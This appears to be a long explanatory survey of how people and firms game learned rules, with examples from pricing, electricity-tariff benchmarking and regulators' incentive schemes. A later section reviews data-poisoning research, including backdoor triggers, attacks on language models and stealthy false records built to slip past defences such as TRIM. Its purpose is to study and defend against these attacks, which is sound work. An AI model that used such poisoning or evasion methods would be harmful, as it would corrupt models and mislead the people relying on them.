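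Finding the optimal model is harder than finding a stable one. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains, a designer can check stability by refitting one model to the data it produced, but to confirm an optimum it must compare every candidate on the data that each would produce. Few authorities could test dozens of tariffs on real firms to make that comparison. The survey also notes that the basic theory assumes the data depend only on the model in use, not on earlier ones. In practice, firms' responses to earlier models persist, as when a hospital still employs the coding specialists it hired to exploit last year's rule.

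### Sellers that learn prices from their buyers

A seller that learns what to charge from its own sales is exposed in the same way. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies a seller that sets each buyer's price from the buyer's characteristics. It cites evidence that Home Depot, a US hardware chain, charged Android users more. A buyer can avoid the higher price by using a browser plugin to disguise the device, but the disguise does not change what the buyer is willing to pay. In the paper's model, the seller sees only the altered characteristics and whether a sale took place. The buyer's cost of altering the characteristics is quadratic, like the hospital's.

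A seller that ignores such manipulation loses an amount that grows in proportion to the number of sales, T. To reduce this loss, the seller can first set prices at random for a period and use the undistorted data from that period to estimate how buyers' characteristics relate to their willingness to pay. It can then work out how far buyers will distort their data once prices depend on it, and undo the distortion, much as the insurer could subtract β/c from every severity score if all hospitals had the same known c. The loss then grows with the square root of T, and Liu and colleagues prove that no policy can do better in their setting. Ignoring constants, a seller making 10,000 sales would lose 10,000 dollars without the correction and 100 dollars with it.

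If the seller does not know what manipulation costs buyers, it can compare what the same buyers report under random prices and under targeted ones. The model assumes that buyers care only about today's price, but this comparison needs buyers who come back, and buyers who expect to come back have a reason to lie even when today's price is random.

Golrezaei, Javanmard and Mirrokni (2020), in *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning*, study a seller who repeatedly auctions advertising space to the same advertisers, who think ahead. The highest bidder wins if its bid reaches the reserve price set for that bidder, and it pays the larger of that reserve and the second-highest bid. An advertiser does best by bidding honestly in a single auction, but over many auctions it may bid low so that the seller underestimates how much it values the space and sets lower reserves later.

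The pricing policy limits this manipulation in two ways. First, when the seller estimates a buyer's value, it uses who won and ignores how much that buyer bid. Suppose an advertiser values a slot at 10 dollars and needs to bid more than 6 to win it. If it bids 7 instead of 10, it still wins at a price of 6, and the seller records the same win. To look like a low-value buyer, it would have to bid below 6, lose the slot and give up a profit of 4 dollars. Second, the seller updates its estimates only between episodes, each twice as long as the last, so a buyer who sacrifices a slot today has to wait for the benefit. If the buyer discounts the future by 10 percent per auction, a dollar saved 20 auctions from now is worth about 12 cents to it today.

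If the seller knows how buyers' valuations vary at random, its loss grows only roughly as (log T)². If it has to estimate a fixed but unknown pattern of variation, the loss grows roughly as √T. If the pattern keeps changing, the loss grows roughly as T^(2/3), even when measured against a more cautious benchmark.

These results all depend on buyers being less patient than the seller. Golrezaei and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Amin and co-authors that when a buyer is as patient as the seller, no learning method can keep the loss from growing in proportion to time. An advertiser trying to reach someone who has just visited its website may well be impatient, but a power-network company that expects to face the same regulator for forty years probably isn't. Delaying the effect of the company's data would therefore do little to keep it honest.

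For patient buyers, Golrezaei and colleagues point to a method by Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2017), which sets each buyer's reserve from the other buyers' bids. It can earn nearly all of the best achievable revenue, but falls slightly short in every auction. The method assumes that buyers are alike, which is true in few regulated industries. In an article for general readers, Golrezaei suggests that censoring data in this way could also help in financial markets, but warns that it is "not a foolproof solution".

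### Learning from a verified sample

An authority that cannot set random prices may still be able to check some of its data thoroughly. In *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*, Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh (2020) assume that the authority fits a linear model to a small verified sample and then applies it to unverified data. This keeps false reports out of the training data, which poisoning attacks usually target, so the remaining problem is manipulation at decision time.

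For each case in the sample, the authority knows the true characteristics x, the true outcome y and the prediction z that the data's provider would like to get. The provider later picks the false characteristics that bring the prediction close to z without straying too far from the truth. With a single characteristic and a coefficient w, the resulting prediction is a weighted average of the honest prediction and z, in which z has a weight of

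w² / (w² + γ)

and γ is the cost of manipulation. Suppose the honest prediction of a customer's medical bills is 10,000 dollars and the customer would like it to be 9,700. If w is 2 and γ is 4, the weight is one half and the prediction comes out at 9,850. With w at 1 the weight falls to one fifth, and the prediction would be 9,940 if the honest one were unchanged. Smaller coefficients again make manipulation less effective, at some cost in accuracy on honest data.

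Bishop and colleagues found a way to compute the best coefficients exactly, where earlier methods could stop at a solution that was only better than its neighbours. They tested it on records of 1,338 people's medical charges, simulating customers who wanted their predicted bill to be 100 or 300 dollars lower. They compared it with ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks coefficients and is the best choice against an opponent who only wants the model to fail. Over the upper part of the range of manipulation costs they tried, their predictions were on average at least 45 dollars more accurate for customers seeking the 100-dollar reduction and 120 dollars for those seeking 300. Ehrenberg and colleagues also found that preparing for an opponent's actual motive helps.

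The method's main weakness is that it requires knowing z. An insurer can guess that customers want lower quotes, but it would also have to know how much lower, and Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that providers' aims may be impossible to know in advance. Verification also doesn't address manipulation through real actions, such as the delayed drug order.

### Biased, uninformed and constrained subjects

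Some of this theory holds even if subjects neither know the rule exactly nor calculate their best response to it, although a common objection is that real subjects do neither. Their ignorance gives an authority only limited protection. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is unreliable, because details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. The buyers in Liu and colleagues' model don't know the seller's estimates, yet they still distort their data enough to cause large losses for a seller who ignores the manipulation. Perdomo and colleagues' convergence result requires the data to respond weakly enough to the model, but it doesn't assume that subjects calculate anything.

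Subjects' errors of judgement matter more when the designer has built the rule around a specific response from them. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) considers three errors that behavioural economists have documented: people weigh losses more heavily than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and overestimate small probabilities. These errors can make a rule designed for perfectly rational subjects fail in two directions.

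A rule can defend too much against manipulation. In the clinic example with the threshold of 80, suppose each clinic weighs each dollar spent on padding as if it were two. A clinic will then pad its list only if it needs fewer than ten names, so clinics with 61 to 70 real patients won't pad and will lose a supplement they deserve. The insurer would have done better with a threshold of 70. A rule can also defend too little. If clinics overestimate the benefits of padding, some with 55 real patients will spend 2,500 dollars to collect 2,000, and they will reach the threshold of 80.

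Lv and colleagues build the three biases into their model of how subjects respond, and report that classifiers trained this way perform well on synthetic and real data sets. To use the method, an authority would need to know how strong the biases are among the subjects it regulates. Much of the evidence for these biases comes from individuals making personal choices. A drug maker whose lawyers and accountants review each filing may fit the rational model better than a loan applicant does.

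Imperfect rationality does not necessarily rescue the designer either. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a leader who sets incentives for the same follower over T rounds. The follower has a private characteristic, which the leader estimates from noisy observations of its behaviour. By acting against its immediate interest, the follower can mislead the leader and gain later. A budget C caps the expected total of its squared deviations. The leader's loss, measured against a leader who knows the characteristic, then grows at the rate

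max{log T, min{C, T}}

For T = 10,000 rounds, log T is about 9. Ignoring constants, the leader loses about 9 units to a follower with no manipulation budget, about 100 to one with a budget of 100, and about 10,000 to one with a budget of 10,000. A simple learning method achieves this rate, and no method can do better in the worst case.

The limit holds even for followers who are only roughly rational. If the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so that a follower can fall short of its best strategy by a small fixed amount in every round, the leader's loss still grows linearly. The proof relies on the fact that if the leader can tell two similar types of follower apart, one type can gain by imitating the other. The imitation works better the more accurately the leader learns.

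A little manipulation can help the leader. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which the leader's learning method is biased and a follower with a small budget happens to push the estimate back towards the truth. With a larger budget, the follower pushes the estimate too far and the leader's loss rises again. An authority could hardly rely on manipulation to offset its bias, but it can influence the budget through audits and fines, which make every deviation more expensive.

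## Simulated and reported gaming of the cost comparisons that set electricity tariffs

The companies that run local power networks have no competitors in their own areas, so regulators decide how much they may charge. A regulator that simply refunded a company's costs would give it little reason to cut them. Many regulators therefore set a revenue cap, usually for three to five years at a time, and let the company keep whatever it saves until the next review. Jamasb and Pollitt (2007), in *Incentive Regulation of Electricity Distribution Networks*, describe the British version. The cap covers running costs, depreciation and a return on the capital invested in the network. Between reviews it follows a simple rule:

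next year's cap = this year's cap × (1 + inflation − X)

The X-factor is the yearly cut in a company's allowed revenue, after inflation, that the regulator requires. If inflation is 3 percent and the X-factor is 5 percent, a company allowed to collect 100 million pounds this year can collect 98 million next year.

The regulator reassesses costs at each review, so a saving is worth most to the company just after one. Jamasb and Pollitt report that British companies at one time kept 27 percent of the value of a saving made in the first year of a review period, but only 6 percent of one made in the last year. A manager who discovers a saving late in the period may therefore do better to wait until after the review, which is real-action manipulation, like the delayed drug order.

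To set X-factors for individual companies, a regulator needs to know how inefficient each one is. It usually works this out by benchmarking costs that the companies report themselves.

### Scoring companies against the best

Data envelopment analysis, or DEA, is a popular benchmarking method among electricity regulators. It gives each company a score of up to 100 percent by asking how cheaply a blend of other companies could do the same work. With a single measure of cost, c, and several outputs, y, the score θ of company i is the solution to a linear program:

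minimise θ, subject to

λ₁y₁ + λ₂y₂ + … + λₙyₙ ≥ yᵢ for every output

λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂ + … + λₙcₙ ≤ θcᵢ

every λ ≥ 0

Each λ is the portion of one company that goes into the blend. The blend must deliver at least as much of every output as company i, and θ is the smallest fraction of company i's cost at which some blend can do so. If no blend is cheaper, company i scores 100 percent and is part of the efficient frontier.

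Suppose companies A and B each spend 10 million dollars a year. A serves 100,000 customers over 1,000 km of line, and B serves 40,000 over 3,000 km. Company C serves 70,000 customers over 2,000 km and spends 16 million. Half of A plus half of B would serve as many customers over as much line as C for 10 million, so C scores 10/16, or 62.5 percent. If A pads its costs to 11 million, A still scores 100 percent, because no combination of B and C could match its output for less. C's score rises to 65.6 percent, even though its own costs and output are unchanged.

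The regulator doesn't have to specify in advance how costs depend on customers or cable, but an error in a frontier company's data affects the score of every company compared with it.

### Padding the base year

Jamasb, Nillesen and Pollitt (2004), in *Strategic behaviour under regulatory benchmarking*, simulated what companies could gain by gaming such a comparison. They used data from the year 2000 on the costs and outputs of 28 utilities in the north-eastern United States. Their DEA model had one input, running costs, and three outputs: electricity delivered, number of customers and length of network. The scores ranged from 22.6 to 100 percent, with four utilities on the frontier.

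The simulated regulator multiplies each company's running costs by its score to get an efficient cost level, then gives the company five years to reach it. It also expects the efficient level to fall by 1 percent a year. Because there is a limit to how fast a badly run company can cut costs, the regulator caps the cuts required to close the gap at 8 percent a year, a limit the Dutch regulator had used.

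Firm 5 had running costs of 94.8 million dollars and a score of 67.6 percent. It would have to cut costs by about 7.5 percent a year to close the gap, not counting the extra 1 percent. Jamasb and colleagues then raised Firm 5's base-year costs and left the other companies' data unchanged.

| Padding of base-year costs | Score | Yearly cut needed to close the gap | Allowed running costs over five years | Gain |
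|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 7.5% | $367.5m | – |
| 1% | 66.9% | 7.7% | $369.2m | 0.4% |
| 5% | 64.3% | 8.4%, limited to 8% | $380.9m | 3.6% |
| 10% | 61.4% | 9.3%, limited to 8% | $399.4m | 8.7% |

Firm 5 gains from padding its costs, even though padding makes it look less efficient. Its score falls in proportion to the padding, so its efficient cost level, which is its score times its cost, stays at about 64 million dollars. But the company starts its five-year descent to that level from a higher point, so it can collect more in every year on the way down. By the same arithmetic, this alone would be worth about 2.2 percent of allowed running costs with 5 percent padding and 4.3 percent with 10 percent padding. The rest of the gain comes from the limit on the X-factor, because Firm 5 no longer has to reach the efficient level by the end of the period.

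If Firm 5 actually spent the extra 5 percent, it would pay 4.7 million dollars in the base year to collect another 13.3 million over the following five years. If it only moved costs into the network's accounts from another part of the business, it would collect the extra 13.3 million at almost no cost.

Of the five companies that Jamasb and colleagues followed, the two on the frontier kept all of a 10 percent cost increase because their scores stayed at 100 percent. The two least efficient, Firms 1 and 2, also kept all of it. To close the gap, Firm 1 would have needed to cut costs by 10.4 percent a year and Firm 2 by 17.5 percent, so both were already at the limit on required cuts. A lower score could not increase those cuts, while a higher starting cost raised every year's allowance. Both firms gained slightly more than 10 percent because the regulator applies the 1 percent yearly improvement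 to the efficient level of cost, which padding does not change.

The limit on required cost cuts is meant to spare struggling companies from impossible targets, but it also removes their penalty for padding their costs. When companies have five years to close the gap, the limit applies to any that score below about 66 percent in the cost comparison. Nineteen of the 28 utilities scored below that level, and under the same rules none of them would have been worse off with a higher base-year cost. Raising the limit would restore the penalty but require cuts that some companies could not make.

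The simulation changes one utility's costs at a time. If all 28 utilities had padded their costs by 10 percent, no score would have changed, because DEA only compares costs with one another. Every allowance would still have risen by 10 percent.

### Changing the variables or the companies

Jamasb and colleagues also tested what a company could gain by influencing the model itself. DEA normally weights each company's outputs in the way that gives it the highest score. They instead used fixed weights like those of the British regulator, with 50 percent for customers and 25 percent each for electricity delivered and network length. Firm 3 dropped off the frontier to a score of 87.4 percent and lost 7.5 percent of its allowance. Firms 1 and 2 also scored lower but gained about half a percent, again because of the limit on X-factors. The companies would therefore have lobbied against one another,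 which may make this kind of influence harder to exert than padding.

A merger gave a larger gain. When Firm 3, which had helped set the standard for others, merged with Firm 5, its low costs were averaged with Firm 5's higher ones. The merged company scored 91.5 percent and could collect 58.5 million dollars (10.1 percent) more over five years than the two separate companies, without reducing any costs. The score of Firm 1, which was not part of the merger, rose by almost ten points because it no longer had to match Firm 3. According to Jamasb and colleagues, the British regulator estimated the cost of the information lost in a merger of electricity distributors at 32 million pounds, and reduced the merged companies' revenue by that amount over five years.

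### What regulators have seen

Before running the simulation, Jamasb and colleagues surveyed eight electricity regulators that used frontier benchmarking. All eight reported possible gaming of costs, such as moving them between electricity and gas or water businesses, or between generation and distribution. They also all reported possible attempts to influence the method, including the choice of model and variables and the information companies disclosed. Two mentioned mergers. *Gaming the Regulator* (Jamasb, Nillesen and Pollitt, 2003), the full account of the survey, describes the result of gaming as "virtual rather than true" improvements in performance.

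Gaming of this kind need not be illegal. Jamasb and colleagues regard it as firms getting the best result they can from the regulator's model within the limits of accounting, tax and company law. For example, a group that runs gas and electricity networks from one head office has to divide the rent between them, and there may be several defensible ways to do so. If the group chooses the most profitable one, the regulator can suspect that profit was the motive but can rarely prove it.

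The simulation shows how much a company could gain from gaming, but neither it nor the survey shows how many companies do it or how much they pad their costs. The survey covers eight regulators, who mostly had to infer motives from results, and it counts types of gaming rather than cases. Jamasb and Pollitt cite Di Tella and Dyck (2002), who studied real companies' costs over time and found that the costs of Chilean electricity distributors followed a downward trend but rose about 1.4 percent above it in the year before each price review. In the simulation, padding of that size would have been worth roughly 0.6 percent to Firm 5, much less than in the headline cases.

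### Paying companies for honest forecasts

A company can sometimes gain more from its capital spending figures than from its running costs. Pollitt (2026), in *The role of benchmarking in incentive regulation*, gives figures for United Utilities, a British company allowed to collect 220.9 million pounds in 2005–06. A 5 percent change in its efficiency score was worth 3.4 million pounds, while a 10 percent change in its capital spending was worth 11.2 million. Capital plans are also harder to audit, because there are no invoices yet for a cable the company expects to lay in four years.

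Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, faced this problem when it set the caps for 2005 to 2010. Its *Electricity Distribution Price Control Review* (2004) records that it hired the engineering consultants PB Power to review each company's plans, but the consultants could not know everything the companies knew. Earlier that year Ofgem (2004) had proposed a sliding scale, which economists call a menu of contracts. Under it, a company with a poorly justified forecast could spend more than it had justified but would earn less by underspending. Jamasb and Pollitt describe a company that forecast 140 million pounds when PB Power estimated 100 million. If it then spent 100 million, it received a bonus of 0.6 million, while a company that had forecast and spent 100 million received 4.5 million.

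Ofgem later extended the menu from capital spending to total spending and called it the Information Quality Incentive. A company's reward under the scheme is

reward = share × (allowance − actual spending) + fixed payment

and its forecast determines all three terms. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) sets out a version in which the regulator's own estimate, the baseline, is 100 million pounds. A company that forecasts 100 million gets an allowance of 100 million, keeps 50 percent of any saving and receives 2.5 million on top. One that forecasts 120 million gets an allowance of 105 million, keeps 45 percent and pays 0.25 million. The table gives the resulting rewards in millions of pounds.

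| Actual spending | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **2.50** | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| 110 | −2.50 | **−2.38** | −2.50 | −2.88 |
| 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | **−7.00** | −7.13 |
| 130 | −12.50 | −11.88 | −11.50 | **−11.38** |

In every row, the company does best when its forecast matches its spending. A higher forecast brings a larger allowance, but the company gives up part of its fixed payment and a share of its savings. A higher forecast is therefore worthwhile only for a company that really expects to spend more.

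However, the penalty for a wrong forecast is small. In millions of pounds, it is the square of the error divided by 800, so overstating by 10 million pounds costs about 125,000 pounds and overstating by 20 million costs half a million. A modest exaggeration therefore costs almost nothing, as with the squared cost of lying in the theory of misreporting. Ofgem gives a similar example from the gas distribution version of the menu, in which a company that forecast 105 million pounds and spent 85 million lost only 0.3 million because its forecast was wrong.

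Honest forecasting is also a company's best strategy only if its forecast does not affect the regulator's baseline. Suppose a company that expects to spend 110 million pounds forecasts 120 million instead, and the regulator responds by raising its baseline by 1 million. The company gains roughly half a million pounds from the higher baseline, about four times what it loses by exaggerating. When Ofgem considered redesigning the menu in 2018, one of its aims was to reduce the effect of companies' forecasts on the scheme.

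By then the menu had been in use for several years under RIIO, Ofgem's framework for setting revenue caps since 2013. More than halfway through the first round, Ofgem found that the forecasts companies had submitted were systematically higher than what they now expected to spend, by as much as 23 percent in one group. It conceded that some of the gap could reflect real savings, which the scheme was meant to encourage. Exaggerated forecasts and efficiency gains both leave spending below forecast, so the gap is only an upper limit on the exaggeration.

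Ofgem considered three replacements:

- A steeper menu would have raised the cost of the inaccurate gas forecast from 0.3 to 2 million pounds.
- A scheme used by Ofwat, the water regulator, lets a company keep a larger share of its savings if its forecast is below the regulator's estimate. Ofgem wondered whether companies would still submit low forecasts if the regulator might use them to cut allowances.
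- A blended share depends on how much of a company's spending the regulator can estimate independently. If it can estimate 600 of every 1,000 pounds and applies a share of 50 percent to that part and zero to the rest, the company keeps 30 percent of its savings overall.

The blended share addresses the source of the problem most directly, because the company earns little by underspending an allowance based mainly on its own claims. But the company also has little reason to save money on those items.

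The trade magazine Utility Week reported that Ofgem planned to drop the menu for the second round of RIIO. The replacement included a Business Plan Incentive. Northern Gas Networks' *BPI incentives at the RIIO GD3* (2025) explains that in the current gas distribution round, this incentive raises or lowers the return allowed to shareholders, depending on how good and how ambitious Ofgem judges the company's plan to be. Because a company can't compute its best forecast from a judgement of quality, as it could from the old menu, the new incentive is harder to game but also harder to follow. In Utility Week's *RIIO2 business plan incentive ‘remains a mystery’*, Maxine Frerk, a former partner at Ofgem, said she could not tell why some companies had received rewards and others penalties.

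### Cost comparisons in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany

Pollitt's review of three countries shows how regulators have changed their cost comparisons since the first rounds. The Dutch regulator started most abruptly. In 2000 it scored 19 distribution companies with DEA, without checking the results against another method or adjusting for local conditions. It gave companies below the 8 percent limit three years to remove all their measured inefficiency. The companies challenged the decisions in about 300 court cases, and the regulator later moved to a yardstick based on the industry's average cost.

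Under yardstick regulation, a company's own costs have much less weight. A company that accounts for a tenth of the industry's costs and pads them by 10 percent raises the average by 1 percent, and its rivals benefit too. Using the average offers no protection if every company pads its costs.

Germany has far more companies, so its regulator has more statistical options. It began with data on 328 electricity distributors and had 205 left after removing outliers. It calculates four efficiency scores for each company by applying both DEA and a statistical method that allows for measurement error to each of two measures of total cost. The company receives the highest of the four scores, or 60 percent if all four are lower. This floor has the same weakness as the Dutch limit on X-factors, since a company whose scores are all below it loses nothing by looking less efficient. Few companies can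 be near the floor now, because the average score reached 95.9 percent in 2024. The regulator has proposed to drop DEA from 2029 and raise the floor to 70 percent.

In Britain, Ofgem has put much of its effort into cleaning the data. For the 2005 to 2010 caps, it made 13 adjustments to the figures from its 14 companies before comparing them. It fitted a regression line to running costs and lowered the line to the level of the best quarter of companies. Ofgem preferred this method to a frontier that relied on a single company. The method also prevents any one company from shifting the standard far by misreporting. For 2023 to 2028, Ofgem combined three whole-company models with a comparison of individual activities, and gave the comparison half the weight. One of the four models used only projected costs. Pollitt concludes that past performance now counts for much less in setting X-factors.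 If the projections draw on the companies' plans, companies regain some of the incentive to exaggerate their forecasts.

Pollitt recommends using several methods, cleaning the data and leaving room for error, for example by capping X-factors or giving companies longer to close the efficiency gap. Where the methods seem equally reliable, he would give each company the highest score it gets from any of them. This protects companies from a faulty model and makes the result easier to defend in court, but it also means a company needs to score well in only one model. Jamasb and colleagues suggested averaging competing models instead, which reduces the effect of gaming any one of them.

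Pollitt also expects any benchmarking method to become less useful over time. The largest differences between companies show up in the early rounds, leaving less to find in later ones. Companies also become harder to compare as some take on batteries, solar power and electric cars faster than others. He applies the Lucas critique here too, because companies adapt to the model. The rise in German scores from an average of 92.2 percent in 2008 could have come from companies becoming more efficient or from companies learning to suit the model.

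Of 24 European countries, ten used frontier methods in 2009 and eight did in 2025. Pollitt advises using a method for a while, dropping it and returning to it later, so that companies go some years without that particular model to game.

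## Laboratory attacks on training data

Before comparing costs, the German regulator excluded more than a third of its electricity distributors as outliers. This removes typing errors and crude lies, but only when the bad data look unusual. Security researchers test such defences with false data designed to exploit how a model learns. They attack regressions, forecasts, classifiers and language models rather than working tariffs, and they usually assume that the attacker can invent whole records, which few people or firms that supply data in practice can do.

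### An attack as a two-level problem

The attacker chooses the false records first and the defender fits the model afterwards. The attacker therefore has to work out what each choice would do to the fit:

choose P to maximise G(θ*)

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(honest data + P; θ)

P is the set of false records, θ is the model's parameters, L is the defender's measure of error, and G is the attacker's objective. The second line is ordinary model fitting. The attacker solves the first line knowing that the defender will then solve the second.

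Suppose a regulator fits a line through zero to companies' costs and customer numbers. By least squares, its slope is

slope = sum of (customers × cost) / sum of (customers²)

Four honest companies serve 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 and 400,000 customers at a cost of 100 dollars each, so the line fitted to their costs has a slope of 100 dollars per customer. An attacker can add one invented company with up to 400,000 customers and costs of up to 60 million dollars. Setting both to the maximum raises the slope to 117 dollars. A company with 240,000 customers and the same costs raises it to 124, because 60 million dollars is further above the honest cost of serving 240,000 customers than of serving 400,000. With only 100,000 customers, the invented company would look even more expensive, but it would pull the line less and the slope would be 116. With dozens of variables and hundreds of records,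 attackers cannot solve the problem this directly, so they search for good points by repeatedly adjusting the false records a little and refitting the model.

There are three kinds of attack, depending on the choice of G. An attacker who wants to degrade the model sets G to the model's overall error and doesn't care whether predictions come out too high or too low. An attacker who wants to shift particular outputs sets G to, say, the allowed revenue of one company. The third kind of attack plants a trigger, or backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a certain pattern appears in its input, and then gives the output the attacker chose.

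A seller who wants a higher price would normally choose the second kind. Most poisoning research on regression has studied the first, so its damage figures measure how badly an attacker can spoil a fit, not how much a seller could earn from an attack.

### Linear regression and TRIM

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues describe *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) as the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. They used three public datasets, which covered doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on peer-to-peer loans, and house prices. They took 1,400 records from each, used a third for training, and added false records that made up 4 to 20 percent of the training data.

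Earlier attacks on classifiers altered the predictors in each false record but not its label. When a model predicts numbers, the attacker can also finely adjust the outcome in each false record. This helped make the best attack tested up to 6.8 times as damaging as one adapted from the earlier work. In the worst case, the poisoned model's mean squared error was 155.7 times that of the clean model. Under one common type of regression, the median change in a patient's predicted warfarin dose was 139 percent at a poisoning rate of 20 percent, and 75 percent at a rate of 8 percent.

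The loan data is the closest of the three datasets to a pricing problem. The attack did less damage there because a linear model already fitted the clean data poorly, which left less accuracy to lose.

A company that reports data rarely sees its rivals' data, but it may not need to in order to poison a model. When Jagielski and colleagues built poisoned data from a substitute dataset, it usually did about as much damage as poisoned data built from the real one. A simpler attack, which needed only the averages and correlations in the data and the ability to query the model, was generally slightly less effective but much faster. Keeping companies' returns confidential therefore offers limited protection if similar data is available elsewhere.

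The same paper introduced a defence called TRIM, which works as follows:

1. Estimate how many records are false, and call the number of remaining records n.
2. Fit the model to n records picked at random.
3. Measure how far every record lies from the fitted line, and keep the n closest.
4. Refit the model to those records, and repeat from step 3 until the error stops falling.

Suppose TRIM's first random pick in the four-company example includes the invented company and leaves out the largest honest one. The slope is then 144 dollars. The invented company still lies furthest from the line, so TRIM drops it, and the next fit gives the correct slope of 100 dollars.

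In the tests by Jagielski and colleagues, the TRIM defence kept the error within 1 percent of the clean model's. Older methods did much worse. For one type of regression model, Huber regression, which limits the influence of outlying points, left the error on house prices 3.3 times higher than using no defence.

TRIM also comes with a guarantee, and the reasoning behind it shows where it runs out. Suppose there are a false records for every honest one. TRIM looks for the n records that a line fits best. It could always choose the n honest records and the honest line, so its best choice has a total squared error no larger than theirs. At most an of the records it keeps are false, which leaves at least (1 − a)n honest ones. Their average error is therefore at most

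1 / (1 − a)

times the average error of the honest fit. With 20 false records for every 100 honest ones, the error is at most 1.25 times as large on at least 80 percent of the honest data. With 80 false records for every 100, it could be five times as large, and the guarantee covers only a fifth of the honest data. Even this assumes that TRIM finds the best possible subset, when in practice it may stop at one that is only better than its neighbours.

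### False data that resembles honest data

The attacks of 2018 mostly pushed false records to the edge of the permitted range. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues argue that a sensible attacker would avoid this, because a defender who notices the poison can throw away the whole training set. They give their attacker two aims:

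s × damage − (1 − s) × risk of detection

When s is 1, the attacker cares only about damage. As s falls, the false records move towards the honest ones, and the risk measure favours positions around the edge of the normal scatter. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not which defence the victim uses.

The experiments used data on loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of household appliances. The stealthier attacks did less damage to an undefended model, but they evaded TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, a method that looks for records with an unusual influence on the fit. When the attacker put most weight on stealth, most defences made predictions worse than using no defence. Neural networks were even harder to defend.

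A small example shows how a defence can do harm. Suppose a regulator averages companies' costs per customer. Five honest companies report 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 dollars. A group of companies reports 125 dollars for each of its subsidiaries, although the true cost of each is 100 dollars per customer. The correct average is therefore 100 dollars, however many subsidiaries there are. The table assumes that TRIM starts from the plain average and knows exactly how many returns are false.

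| False returns | Share of all returns | Plain average | Median | TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | $104 | $105 | $109 |
| 2 | 29% | $107 | $110 | $116 |
| 4 | 44% | $111 | $120 | $124 |

TRIM does worse than the plain average in every row. With four false returns, it keeps all four and the honest company at 120 dollars, because those five figures are close together. The honest companies' figures differ by as much as 40 dollars, so they look like the outliers. TRIM's guarantee still holds, but with four false returns and five honest ones, it covers only one honest company.

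TRIM handles a single extreme lie well. If one subsidiary had claimed 300 dollars, the plain average would have been 133 dollars, but TRIM would have returned 100. A company that knows this has an incentive to lie modestly and consistently. Huber regression has a similar weakness. With four false returns, the honest company at 80 dollars is further from the average than the group is, so Huber regression would reduce the honest company's influence first.

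Carnerero-Cano and colleagues find the same in a synthetic test. TRIM starts to miss false records once they make up about 24 percent of the data, even if the defender sets it to the correct number of false records. A real regulator would have to guess that number, and guessing too high would remove honest companies from the data.

Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a regression that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and rejects records outside a band around the line. False records make the data look noisier, which widens the band, so BayesClean rejects fewer honest records when much of the data is false. It needs no estimate of the number of false records. On the four real datasets, it did better than most other defences once false records passed roughly 20 to 30 percent. In the example with four false returns, a band of two standard deviations would contain all nine companies,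 so a defence of this kind would reject nothing and leave the average at 111 dollars, which is 11 dollars too high but closer than TRIM's 124.

The DUTI defence, which checks records against a small trusted sample, also did well on three of the four datasets. The other methods can only compare the returns with one another, so a group that supplies nearly half of them strongly influences what counts as normal.

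*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) offers a different test, which looks for an anomalous pattern shared by many records in the raw data before anyone fits a model. Its theory covers linear regression and poisoned records that all carry the same signal. It would probably give a regulator false alarms, since a large company's honest returns also share a pattern when the same accountants prepare them all.

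### Certified bounds

A certified defence comes with a proof that poisoning within a stated limit can't change the result by more than a stated amount, whereas tests against known attacks can't rule out a better one.

One defense splits the training data into separate groups, fits a model to each and combines the predictions. Suppose an authority divides 1,020 records at random into 51 groups of 20 and takes the median of the 51 predictions. Each false record can affect only its own group's prediction, so with ten false records the median must stay between the 16th and 36th of the predictions that honest data would have given. But 26 false records, about 2.5 percent of the data, can control the median if each is in a different group. A company that supplies a tenth of the records would have some in most of the groups. The authority could keep all of a company's records in one group, but in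 an industry with a few large companies it would then have few groups, each with a model based largely on one company's figures.

Another approach bounds the effect of poisoning on the training process. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) does this for an attacker who knows the model, the data and the training settings, and its bounds could be combined with the grouping method. According to *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), earlier bounds for neural networks relied on approximations that leave them incomplete, which means they may fail to certify a model that is safe. The paper describes its own method as the first general one to give exact answers for standard training.

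In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who wants to alter one prediction and can change only the labels in the training data. Calculating how much label poisoning the data can withstand before that prediction changes is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so they compute upper and lower bounds instead.

In a weighted average, the most a company can shift the result is its weight multiplied by the range of reports the authority accepts. This bound is exact, so certification cannot prove a smaller one and does little to limit the influence of a company with a large weight. The authority has to reduce that weight, narrow the range or check the company's report against other evidence.

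Most certificates also cover only an attacker who changes the data once, before training begins. Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, point out that an attacker who watches the model learn and adapts can be much stronger, and develop bounds for that case. A company that files a return every year and sees the resulting tariff is well placed to adapt in this way.

### Price and energy forecasts

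Alfeld and colleagues' attack on forecasts avoids the two-level problem because it changes only the inputs to a fitted model, not the model itself. The squared distance between the forecasts and the attacker's preferred path is a quadratic function of those changes, so standard software can find the changes that minimize it.

An attacker may be unable to produce the exact series of forecasts they want. In one of the paper's examples, the forecaster predicts each day's value as half the previous day's value minus 0.6 times the value from the day before that. An attacker can get a forecast of 1 for Wednesday and 10 for Thursday by altering Monday's and Tuesday's values. Friday's forecast must then be 4.4, because it is calculated from those two forecasts.

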